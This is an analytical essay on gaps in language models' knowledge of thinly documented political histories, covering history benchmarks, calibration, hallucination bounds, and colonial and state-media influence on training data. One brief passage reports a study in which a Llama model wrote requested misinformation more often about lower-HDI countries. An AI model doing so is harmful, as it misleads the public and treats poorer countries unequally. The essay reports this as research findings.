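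The effect on a model's answers is probably smaller than the 1,500-fold gap suggests, because recall depends on the logarithm of how often a topic appears. If events followed the same curve as Smith and colleagues' scholarly references, a 100-fold gap would lower the quality of recall by about 0.16 on their scale of 0 to 1, and a 1,500-fold gap by about 0.25. But that slope applies only to the middle of the curve, and an event with one or two usable mentions is probably near the bottom. A model can occasionally learn from so few mentions, as TypewriterLM apparently did with the date of Czechoslovakia's founding, but not reliably.

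The calculation also leaves out modern writing. The old newspapers supply all of the usable mentions if no one has written about the local event since, but only about 5% if 30 web pages now mention it and spell the name correctly.

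## Do models know less about underrepresented political histories?

In most tests, language models know less about the politics of thinly documented places, as expected if famous events leave far more usable text than local ones. The gap is large for basic facts about present-day countries and surprisingly small in the broadest test of historical knowledge, though that test may understate it. Nobody has yet measured how much of any gap comes from archives.

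### The broadest history test

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on entries from Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. It used about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies in 35 areas of the world, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850. Each entry states whether a society had some feature, such as writing, law courts or a hereditary elite, and cites at least one source. Outside experts had reviewed 14,000 of them, and graduate research assistants had compiled the rest.

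For each entry, a model had to say whether the feature was present, absent, "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The inferred answers apply when direct evidence is sparse or missing but indirect evidence suggests that the feature was present or absent. A model therefore had to know both the fact and how certain scholars are of it.

"Present" was the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could get almost half of them right by always giving that answer. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight:

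balanced accuracy = (share correct where the answer is "present" + the same for "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent") / 4

A model that always answers "present" gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the other three, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing. The table lists the published balanced accuracies beside the plain accuracies (the share of correct answers) from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

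| Model | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 38.9% |

The two weakest models had lower plain accuracy than a model that answered "present" every time would have had. The models also struggled with more than telling evidence from inference. When Hauser and colleagues looked only at the "present" and "absent" categories, balanced accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history, but they point out that school history leans towards the West, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how evenly a model's knowledge is spread.

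All seven models are now old. The researchers hoped to test newer ones such as OpenAI's o3, according to *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of them work. In July 2026 the Stanford page still listed only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of models that work through a problem at length before answering, found no systematic tests of such models on historical tasks. Current models would probably score well above 46%, but it is unclear whether the differences between regions would also shrink.

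### What a wrong answer looks like

One worked example that the researchers showed the models is about Jenne-jeno, an early town in the inland delta of the Niger, in what is now Mali. The question is whether the town had local administrators between 250 BCE and 49 CE, and the answer in Seshat is "absent". According to the notes, Jenne-jeno was a market and craft centre whose people apparently had no writing. Archaeologists have found no sign of a temple elite or of an army that projected power into the surrounding country.

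Suppose a model reasoned that a town with so much trade must have had officials, and answered "inferred present". It would be applying a pattern from better-known cities, perhaps in Mesopotamia, to a place where the archaeology suggests there were no officials. A model trained on a lot of text about ancient cities in general and little about West African ones could be expected to make this kind of mistake.

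A model that answered "inferred absent" for full-time administrators at Jenne-jeno would also be marked wrong, although that answer would be reasonable, since Seshat's own notes say only that any executive there "likely" had none. Elsewhere, similar evidence gets different labels. The notes cite a lack of evidence for a more hierarchical society at Cahokia, in North America, in 450–600, and the answer for its hereditary elite is "inferred absent". They also cite a lack of evidence that dead Persian kings were deified, but there the answer is "absent". Some of the models' errors are therefore disagreements over labels rather than errors about history, and the score counts both the same way.

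The prompts may also have lowered the models' scores. As printed in the paper, the general instructions define D as "inferred absent", while the questions define it as "absent". This inconsistency would presumably have affected every region alike.

Models also made mistakes about famous societies. Digital Watch's *AI and LLMs struggle with historical accuracy in advanced tests* mentions incorrect claims about the military of ancient Egypt, a subject with plenty of modern writing about it.

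### Small gaps between regions, larger ones within them

The regional scores are closer together than one might expect. They are balanced accuracies, in per cent.

| Region | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2,178 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Central and South Asia | 8,140 | 40.7 | 46.7 |
| North America | 1,915 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 8,525 | 39.5 | 46.1 |
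| East and South-East Asia | 8,432 | 39.4 | 44.7 |
| Europe | 4,828 | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,547 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Oceania | 1,012 | 35.5 | 38.0 |

Models score lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, and the gap is wider for GPT-4-Turbo than for the average model. But the scores don't support what Peter Turchin, one of the researchers, told the Complexity Science Hub, that models were especially limited in judging societies outside North America and Western Europe. Europe ranks only sixth, and even the North American questions concern Native American societies, since the two areas sampled there are Cahokia and the Finger Lakes.

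The differences within regions are larger. The next table compares pairs of areas that lie in the same part of the world.

| Area | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger Inland Delta | 1,304 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 |
| Ghanaian Coast | 243 | 33.1 | 25.2 | 39.2 |
| Middle Yellow River Valley | 2,815 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| Southern China Hills | 220 | 31.7 | 28.5 | 36.8 |

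GPT-4-Turbo did no better than guessing on the Ghanaian coast, while GPT-4o did almost as well there as on the Niger delta, so a single model's score for one small area is weak evidence. The Chinese gap is more reliable because it appears in both models' scores. The Yellow River valley was the heartland of imperial China, which left an enormous written record. A model that seems accurate on Chinese history may be accurate mostly on the history of the court and its officials. The lowest average, 29.5%, was for the Kapuasi Basin in Borneo. Societies like those in the basin probably left few written records of their own to scan.

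Scores also fell for later periods, from an average of 45.1% for 8000–6000 BCE to 35.7% for 1500–2000 CE. If more documents always meant better answers, we would expect scores to rise instead. A likely reason for the fall is that questions about very early societies are easier to reason out, since it takes little specialist knowledge to guess that a Neolithic village had no fiction.

Only 18% of HiST-LLM's questions concern the years after 1500, and few of those would depend on anything in a colonial newspaper. It is good evidence on whether models know what sort of society Jenne-jeno was, but very weak evidence on whether they know who led a tax revolt in 1924.

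### Other history tests

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, an article in the *Journal of Open Humanities Data*, compared five tests of historical ability. Models did far worse as the tests changed in three ways:

- from questions that may have been in the training data to questions that were not
- from Western history to global history
- from multiple choice to open answers

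The second finding supports a regional gap. But five tests are too few to separate three effects, especially if the tests of global history were also harder in other ways. Hutchinson, who submitted the article in November 2025, concludes that historical reasoning was beyond the leading models, but this may not be true of newer ones.

In his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, the historian Dan Cohen makes the more basic objection that such exams treat intelligence as the ability to answer complicated questions correctly. Historians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and which sources to trust. But a question with one right answer is a sensible test of a model's narrower knowledge, such as who governed a province.

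Several newer tests cover single countries or regions, and they include more recent models. None of them gives a clean score for political history.

**China.** Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the history of the imperial examinations that selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years. Even the best models struggled with complex research questions. The subject is well documented, so a lack of text probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Without a matching test on, say, the British civil service, it is unclear whether the difficulty has anything to do with China.

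**India.** *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes 300 open questions on Indian history, constitutional law, health, agriculture and state government. A language model checked each answer for four expected facts. Sarvam-M, a fairly small Indian model, scored highest, at 60.0%. Two other tests draw on Indian textbooks and exams. *ParamBench* (2025) has 17,275 questions in Hindi, many from the national exam for university teachers. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) includes a question on how many seats the 1946 Cabinet Mission Plan gave the princely states in India's Constituent Assembly. Few web pages outside India are likely to mention the answer, which is 93.

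**The Middle East.** *PalmX 2025* (2025) tests knowledge of Arab and Islamic culture, including the history of Islam. A language model wrote roughly half of its questions on Islamic culture from pages of Mawdoo3, a popular Arabic website, and linguists checked them.

**Africa.** *NaijaFacts* (2026) mainly covers Nigerian official statistics, but it also reports how accurately Claude Opus 5 answered factual questions on all 54 African countries. The model got 46.8% right for South Africa, 42.4% for Cameroon and 39.2% for Lesotho. With about 125 questions per country, these differences could easily be due to chance.

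*ListQA* (2026) tests more broadly whether models can produce complete lists of facts taken from Wikipedia. Models did worst on African and Asian content and best on content about the Americas and Europe, regardless of their size or maker. About 78% of the questions concern North America, so a model could do badly on questions about Africa with almost no effect on its overall score.

### The same question about every country

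The problem with comparing history tests is that a question about Lagos may simply be harder than one about London. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, got round this by asking for the same statistics for every country. They took 11 figures that the World Bank publishes, such as population, unemployment and the share of women in parliament, and put 2,225 questions to each of 20 models from 2023. They scored each answer by its relative error:

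error = |answer − true value| / the larger of the two

If a country has 20 million people and a model's answer is 15 million, the error is 5/20, or 0.25. An answer ten times too large or too small has an error of 0.9.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, about one and a half times as high. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models showed a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, 13 of them European, and the 15 with the highest errors were all poor.

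These are facts about the present, and the models are three years old. The design still gives the fairest comparison available, and it showed a much clearer gap than HiST-LLM did. A history test could use the same design by asking who held a given office in a given year in every colony or province.

Moayeri and colleagues also let one model search the web before each answer. Its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap in error between rich and poor countries from 0.15 to 0.02. This supports the sceptics' point that a chatbot can look up what it never learned, at least when the data is in an online table. Search may help less with other kinds of claims. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South, even when they could consult Wikipedia or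 retrieved sources.

### Four possible causes

A model's low score on an African or Pacific topic could come from missing text, OCR errors, the language of the question or how the researchers built the test. The existing evidence is relevant to each of these possible causes, but it isn't enough to determine how much each one contributes.

OCR errors cannot explain all of the gap, because it also appears where OCR plays almost no part. It appears in recall of World Bank figures, which are published as digital tables. *TiEBe* (2025) tested recall of more than 23,000 facts about notable events from a single recent decade and found substantial differences among 23 regions. News sites mostly reported those events in text that was digital from the start. Whatever causes these gaps would presumably affect older history too, and OCR errors could add to it.

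Missing text is a better candidate, although the figures themselves were probably in the training data. The World Bank's tables cover nearly every country, and models sometimes named the World Bank as their source. The 650 answers that did so had an average error of 0.465, so citing the World Bank was not a sign of accuracy. A single clean table was evidently not enough. Richer countries' figures presumably appear in many other places too, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that recall improves with the amount written on a topic. A country's error had little to do with the size of its population or economy. Moayeri and colleagues also suspect the training data but leave the cause open.

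*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) studies how well models imitate human behaviour, not history, but its method of counting mentions directly is useful here. It took a random sample of a billion tokens from an open pretraining corpus and counted the names of ten large cities in each region, leaving out ambiguous ones such as Hyderabad, a city name found in both India and Pakistan. In regions whose cities appeared more often, models' results more closely followed a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's size or training. The correlation was 0.7 to 0.8, which is only suggestive with so few regions, but the study shows that this kind of counting is practical.

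Models also know less about some parts of the West than others. *CARTE* (2026) found that models knew more about the Paris region than about other parts of France, and that history and heritage were among their weakest topics. The order of the regions was the same in three families of models, which the paper attributes to the amount of training text about each region. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on the Polish school-leaving exam in history, cites an earlier study in which models did worse on the history of all non-English-speaking countries, including France. Comparing Nigeria only with Britain or the United States could therefore make a gap between English-speaking countries and others look like one between the West and the rest.

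The language of the question also matters. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models answered questions about national culture better in English, German, Spanish and Russian than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The mix of languages in the training text explained only part of this. One model, Mixtral, did well in Russian even though its developers trained it mainly on other European languages. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor results in African languages to a shortage of data, and the shortage to policies that have long favoured foreign languages.

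Comparing Spain with Spanish-speaking Latin America partly controls for language. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that models answered cultural questions better in Spanish or Portuguese, but that all of them did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Language can't explain the gap between places, so the cause must be something else, such as the amount of text about each place or the difficulty of the questions.

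### When the test shares the model's gaps

The fourth cause can make a gap look smaller than it is. Seshat's research assistants worked mostly from English-language publications, and models also learn mostly from English. A fact that no scholar has written about in English is therefore likely to be missing from both the model's training text and the test.

In an invented example, two societies each have 1,000 known political facts. English-language books cover 900 of the first society's facts and 100 of the second's. A model knows half of the facts in English-language books and 5% of the rest.

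| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in English books | 900 | 100 |
| Facts recorded only elsewhere | 100 | 900 |
| Score on a test drawn from English books | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all its facts the model knows | 45.5% | 9.5% |

The test shows no difference, even though the model has learned almost five times as much about the first society. This may be part of the reason models score so evenly across regions on HiST-LLM. Much of the scholarship on Mali, for instance, is in French. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and expect the test to become harder for Latin America, China, Japan, Egypt and the Middle East as they add sources in other languages.

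Adding sources won't remove the problem where the sources are sparse. Another worked example, on the Chuuk Islands in Micronesia between 1775 and 1886, relies on accounts from the early twentieth century. Test questions also can't cover anything that no surviving source describes.

Tests based on local textbooks avoid the bias towards English but have other biases. Indian exam questions cover what examiners think students should know, and that material is probably in thousands of revision guides online. A model could do well on such questions and still fail on questions about a district that the syllabus leaves out. The answer key may also favour one side's version of events.

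### A study that could separate the causes

To find out how much archives matter, researchers would need to vary them deliberately. Nigeria would be a good place to try, because Ibadan's library holds both scanned and unscanned newspapers. The study could go like this:

1. Choose two similar groups of newspapers from the same years, one already scanned and one available only on paper. Scan the second group, and have people correct the OCR text of both.
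2. Have Nigerian historians write questions from both groups about local politics, such as who became chief of a town or which market closed in a tax protest.
3. Search an open pretraining corpus for each answer and set aside the questions that modern text already answers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows that such searches are feasible. It counted terms in the Pile and Dolma, the public corpora behind the open models GPT-J and OLMo.
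4. Train five copies of a small model from scratch on the same corpus, changing only the newspapers.
5. Ask each copy every question in English and in Yoruba, and have people grade the answers.

| Copy | Newspapers added to the corpus |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Scanned group, raw OCR |
| 3 | Scanned group, corrected text |
| 4 | Both groups, raw OCR |
| 5 | Both groups, corrected text |

Unrelated text would pad the shorter training sets so that all five copies trained on the same number of tokens. The gap between copies 2 and 3 would measure the harm from OCR errors, and the gap between copies 2 and 4 the harm from leaving newspapers unscanned. If copy 5 beat the others by far more than those two gaps added together, both problems would have to be fixed together, as the earlier arithmetic on usable mentions suggests. If copies 2 to 5 all did about as badly as copy 1, the sceptics would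 be right that adding archives changes little, at least for models of that size.

The gap between English and Yoruba answers would show the effect of the question's language. To measure the effect of the test's sources, the historians could write a second set of questions using only English-language books, including modern ones. If the models did much better on that set, a test like HiST-LLM would overstate what they know.

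The number of questions matters more than it might seem. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups of questions is

questions per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the typical share of correct answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If models get about 30% right and the researchers want to detect a five-point difference, they need 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05², or about 1,340 questions in each group. With 125 questions per country, as in *NaijaFacts*, only differences of about 18 points would show up reliably.

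Training from scratch is expensive, but training a finished model further on the newspapers would be a poor substitute, since models given extra training on rare subjects have learned little about them. Small models also recall fewer rare facts than large ones, so if all five copies failed, the result might reflect their size more than the newspapers. Researchers could reduce that risk by repeating the newspapers several times in the training text, using the same number of repetitions for every copy trained on them.

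Researchers could also test this without training a model. They could count how often an existing open model's corpus mentions each person in clean and in garbled form, and see which count better predicts the model's answers. The weakness is that libraries don't choose newspapers at random. A town whose newspaper they scanned is probably larger and more written about, so the model would know its chiefs better even if it had learned nothing from the scans.

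## How sure are models, and whose account do they repeat?

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, matters most for poorly documented places, because models have learned less about them and readers have few ways to check an answer. In the available tests, models are often nearly certain of wrong answers, though none of the tests measures confidence separately for political history. A confident answer can also match its sources and still be one-sided if the people who ruled a place wrote most of the surviving text about it.

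### Scoring confidence

Most studies of calibration report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers collect a model's confidence in each answer, sort the answers into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and compare the confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model names ten provincial governors, six with 95% confidence and four with 55%. Half the names in each group are right.

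| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 3 | 45 points | 0.6 × 45 = 27 |
| 55% | 4 | 2 | 5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The ECE is 29 points, and nearly all of it comes from answers the model gave with near-certainty. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0, but a score of 0 doesn't make a model's confidence useful. If the model had given all ten names with 50% confidence, its ECE would be 0, and a reader couldn't tell which five were wrong.

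### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors about rarely recorded facts. It shows that for facts a model can't guess from patterns, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text is an approximate lower bound on the error rate of a base model (one that has only been pretrained). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

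A model can give wrong answers even if it has forgotten nothing from its training text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about who held which district post in which year, and 200 of them concern a posting mentioned nowhere else in the corpus. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample as the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further statements from the same kinds of source would therefore concern postings that the corpus never mentions. If asked about one of these, a base model will usually supply a name, because that is what its training text does. The name will almost always be wrong, because there are hundreds of plausible ones.

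Where libraries have scanned few records, this floor is likely to be high. If they had scanned five newspapers from one province, the papers would repeat much of each other's news, and perhaps 5% of the statements about its officials would appear only once. If they had scanned only one newspaper from the next province, the figure might be 70%. OCR errors can raise the floor further. If two newspapers report a posting and OCR garbles the district's name in one of them, the training data will contain two different statements that each appear once.

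Turing's estimate also covers only the kinds of thing the same sources would have reported, so it can't show how much is missing on subjects they ignored.

The formal result is weaker than the 20% example suggests. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of one-off facts, *w* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, is how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training text. For birthdays *w* is 364. If *s* is 20% and δ is 0, the floor is about 18% with 100 million statements and 8% with one million. With 1,000 statements the correction for *N* is more than 200 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful floor. A single colony's records would usually be too few for the theorem to give one, though the reasoning behind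 it still applies.

Other work supports the general idea more than the exact figure. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that its strength varied considerably with model type, model size and data. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier bound becomes meaningless once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

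The minimum error rate doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models, so experiments are needed to find out whether finished chatbots admit ignorance when they should.

### Confidence across languages and regions

The test closest to history is *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers used local sources to write its 1,064 questions in eleven languages, including Thai, Korean and Indonesian, and 261 concern history and collective memory. Most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the 21 models, and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues describe the calibration of GPT-5.2 as reasonable, but its ECE of 34.1 is worse than that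 of the invented model that named ten governors.

Ordinary questions would probably give better figures. The question writers tested their drafts on commercial models, and the team reviewed questions that models answered correctly too often. Selecting questions that models get wrong makes the models' confidence look more misplaced.

The ECE figures also cover all the questions together, so they don't show whether models are more overconfident about history than about, say, customs. Chen and colleagues score the history answers separately, and 15 of the 21 models did worse on them than on the whole test, by up to five points. About 21% of all wrong answers confused historical events or dates. The test leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish.

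Overconfidence seems to be worse outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined answers that models phrased in strongly confident language. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, and the rate was higher in every other language tested, including Mandarin, at 18%. Two Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was confident or hesitant, so readers could not judge accuracy from the wording. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in up to 122 languages, but it used multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reading.

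The evidence by region is mostly about refusals, which are a crude signal of a model's uncertainty. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found that a small Llama model was more likely to refuse questions about sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Pacific islands. That could be sensible caution, but the audit didn't check the answers the model did give, so it can't show whether the model refused the right questions. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more things up about less represented areas, and that refusal rates differed widely between models.

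Models may also comply more often with requests for misinformation about poorer countries. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) filled the same prompt templates with names from every country and counted how often a larger Llama model wrote the requested misinformation. The model did so more often for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, health and education.

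None of these studies measures calibration on political history region by region. HiST-LLM, the broadest history test, couldn't have done so with its published questions, because "don't know" was not one of the four answers models could give. Researchers could easily measure this by collecting a confidence figure with each answer.

### The record that officials left

A model can match its training text perfectly and still repeat one side's story. Suppose a corpus contains ten accounts of why a tax revolt broke out in 1924. Nine are by officials, who blame agitators, and one is a petition from villagers, who blame the tax. A base model whose probabilities matched the text would give agitators as the cause nine times out of ten. Its expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't reveal the problem if the people who wrote the answer key had also relied on the officials' accounts.

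Colonial archives are often one-sided in this way. A present-day government can create a similar imbalance by filling the web with its own account and removing others, and researchers have traced the effects of this on language models in some detail. Most of the evidence on colonial archives comes from history language models, which show what a model learns from old texts when there is little or no modern scholarship to correct them.

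Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained the Ranke-4B models on 80 billion tokens of text, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that models trained this way reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements more reliably than modern models prompted to role-play.

They also cite the scholar Ahmad's warning that history models condense uneven archives and may reproduce colonial hierarchies. Their article includes no measurements of what Ranke-4B writes about colonised peoples, so it does not test this warning.

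The closest thing to a measurement is in *TimeCapsule* (2026), which mapped how closely a history model associated fifty terms from nineteenth-century writing about civilisation and empire. "Progress" fell near "empire" and "dominion" in that model, but near "improvement", "invention" and "machine" in a modern one. This fits what one would expect from Victorian British text, but it is a small result. The mapping method, t-SNE, reduces many dimensions to a flat map and can distort distances. The map also shows associations between words rather than judgements about any particular people.

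An example from Europe shows more clearly how prejudice and false precision can combine. In a test of two models trained on *Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of Polish text from before 1918, the prompt was "The Jewish question in Galicia", a heading typical of the period. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study with invented statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews altogether. A reader might find the second passage more credible because it contains numbers. When given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced an ordinary birth notice.

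The *Wieszcz-XIX* team chose not to suppress prejudiced output, since historians may want to study it. The team's evidence is one sample per prompt and a screen of neutral prompts, and the hostile prompt named the topic.

None of these models should be read as an opinion poll of the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a model limited to old text as an extension of "what was written and preserved" rather than a record of what people in 1930 believed. The two could differ enormously in a colony where few people could publish.

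History models also learn little about decolonisation because the training text for many of them ends around 1930, after which less English text is freely available, as *Chronologic* notes.

### The record that governments publish

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese government text from newspapers into chatbots' answers. They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that originated in government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from the web, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles.

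About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The leaders included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so the state's wording appears in accounts of the past as well as current news. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copies in the data.

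Nobody outside the companies can search the training text of commercial models, so the team tested what the models had memorized. It gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, and they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. That rate was at least as high as the rate for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general.

The team then experimented on Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents, then tuned it in English in the standard way. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model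 answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Commercial chatbots show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time for questions that weren't about China. With a language model as judge, the figure was higher for larger models, at 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

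Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people writing in a country's language might describe it more warmly for other reasons. The researchers accept that no single study settles the matter. The decisive test would be to train a large commercial model without state media, which outsiders can't do.

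The Llama experiment has a worrying implication for the colonial record. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence where training text in a language is scarce and the institution supplies a large, consistent part of it. Mission newspapers could fit that description in some African languages. Researchers could apply the same method to colonial material by searching open corpora for passages from colonial annual reports, then training a small model further on those reports to see whether its answers change.

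Developers can also filter out state media before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did for Russian. The paper points to a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, and argues that Russian text on some topics mostly reflects the state's view because the law suppresses other views. But a filter also selects whose account a model learns, and it cannot supply what censors kept people from writing.

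### One question in several languages

If different languages contain different accounts, a model's answer may depend on the language of the question. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested this with BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question offers the claimants as choices and appears in their languages and in English, for a total of 49 languages. Their measure of bias is:

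bias = (*C* − *N*) / *N*

*C* is how often the model names the country that controls the territory when the question is in that country's language. *N* is the same figure for questions in the other claimants' languages. An unbiased model would score 0 because it would name the same country in every language. Control is only the reference point, and the score doesn't imply that the controlling country is the rightful owner.

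| Model | *C* | *N* | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, a 7-billion-parameter base model | 71.6% | 36.9% | 94.2% |
| BLOOMZ, the same model after instruction tuning | 67.1% | 48.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4, answering as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, answering as a citizen of a claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

(The team read GPT-4's answers from its replies but had to infer the other models' answers from their probabilities, so the two groups are only roughly comparable.)

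GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. The Russian answer did mention international recognition of Ukraine's claim, but someone who asked only in Russian wouldn't know that the main answer depended on the language.

Later tests have found similar effects in newer models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 17 models ten prompts about Taiwan, and 15 of the models took inconsistent positions in Chinese and English. The exceptions, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, had perfect scores in both languages, while Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, scored zero in both. The benchmark treats one position on Taiwan's status as correct, so its scores measure agreement with that position as well as consistency.

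A model's country of origin can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered four East Asian disputes, including one over the women whom Japan's army forced into sexual slavery and one over whether an ancient kingdom belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The Korean model favoured Korea's position in every language. Answers to questions in Chinese leaned towards China, though less consistently, and answers to questions in Japanese rarely favoured Japan. Models often replied neutrally to open questions but showed clearer preferences when given fixed choices, so a neutral reply to an open question doesn't mean the model has no leaning.

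Some of the variation between languages may be random. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put yes-or-no questions about disputed episodes in Romanian history to several models. The average stability of the answers was only about 0.75 to 0.81, depending on the language, so researchers who ask each question only once could mistake an unstable answer for a national bias. *Same question, different history* (2026) covers 21 disputes between nations over who invented or discovered something. As a control, it adds magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which has rival inventors but no dispute between nations. If answers about MRI also changed with the language, national loyalties in the training text wouldn't explain the effect.

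### What post-training can change

One objection to blaming archives is that developers set a chatbot's tone and confidence after pretraining, when they tune it to follow instructions and reward the answers they prefer. There is good evidence that this is true of confidence. OpenAI's figures, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

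Models with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each accurately described 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Llama declined far more questions, so it made things up in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is 95% sure should then answer, since it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, while one that is 50% sure should decline, since it can expect to lose four.

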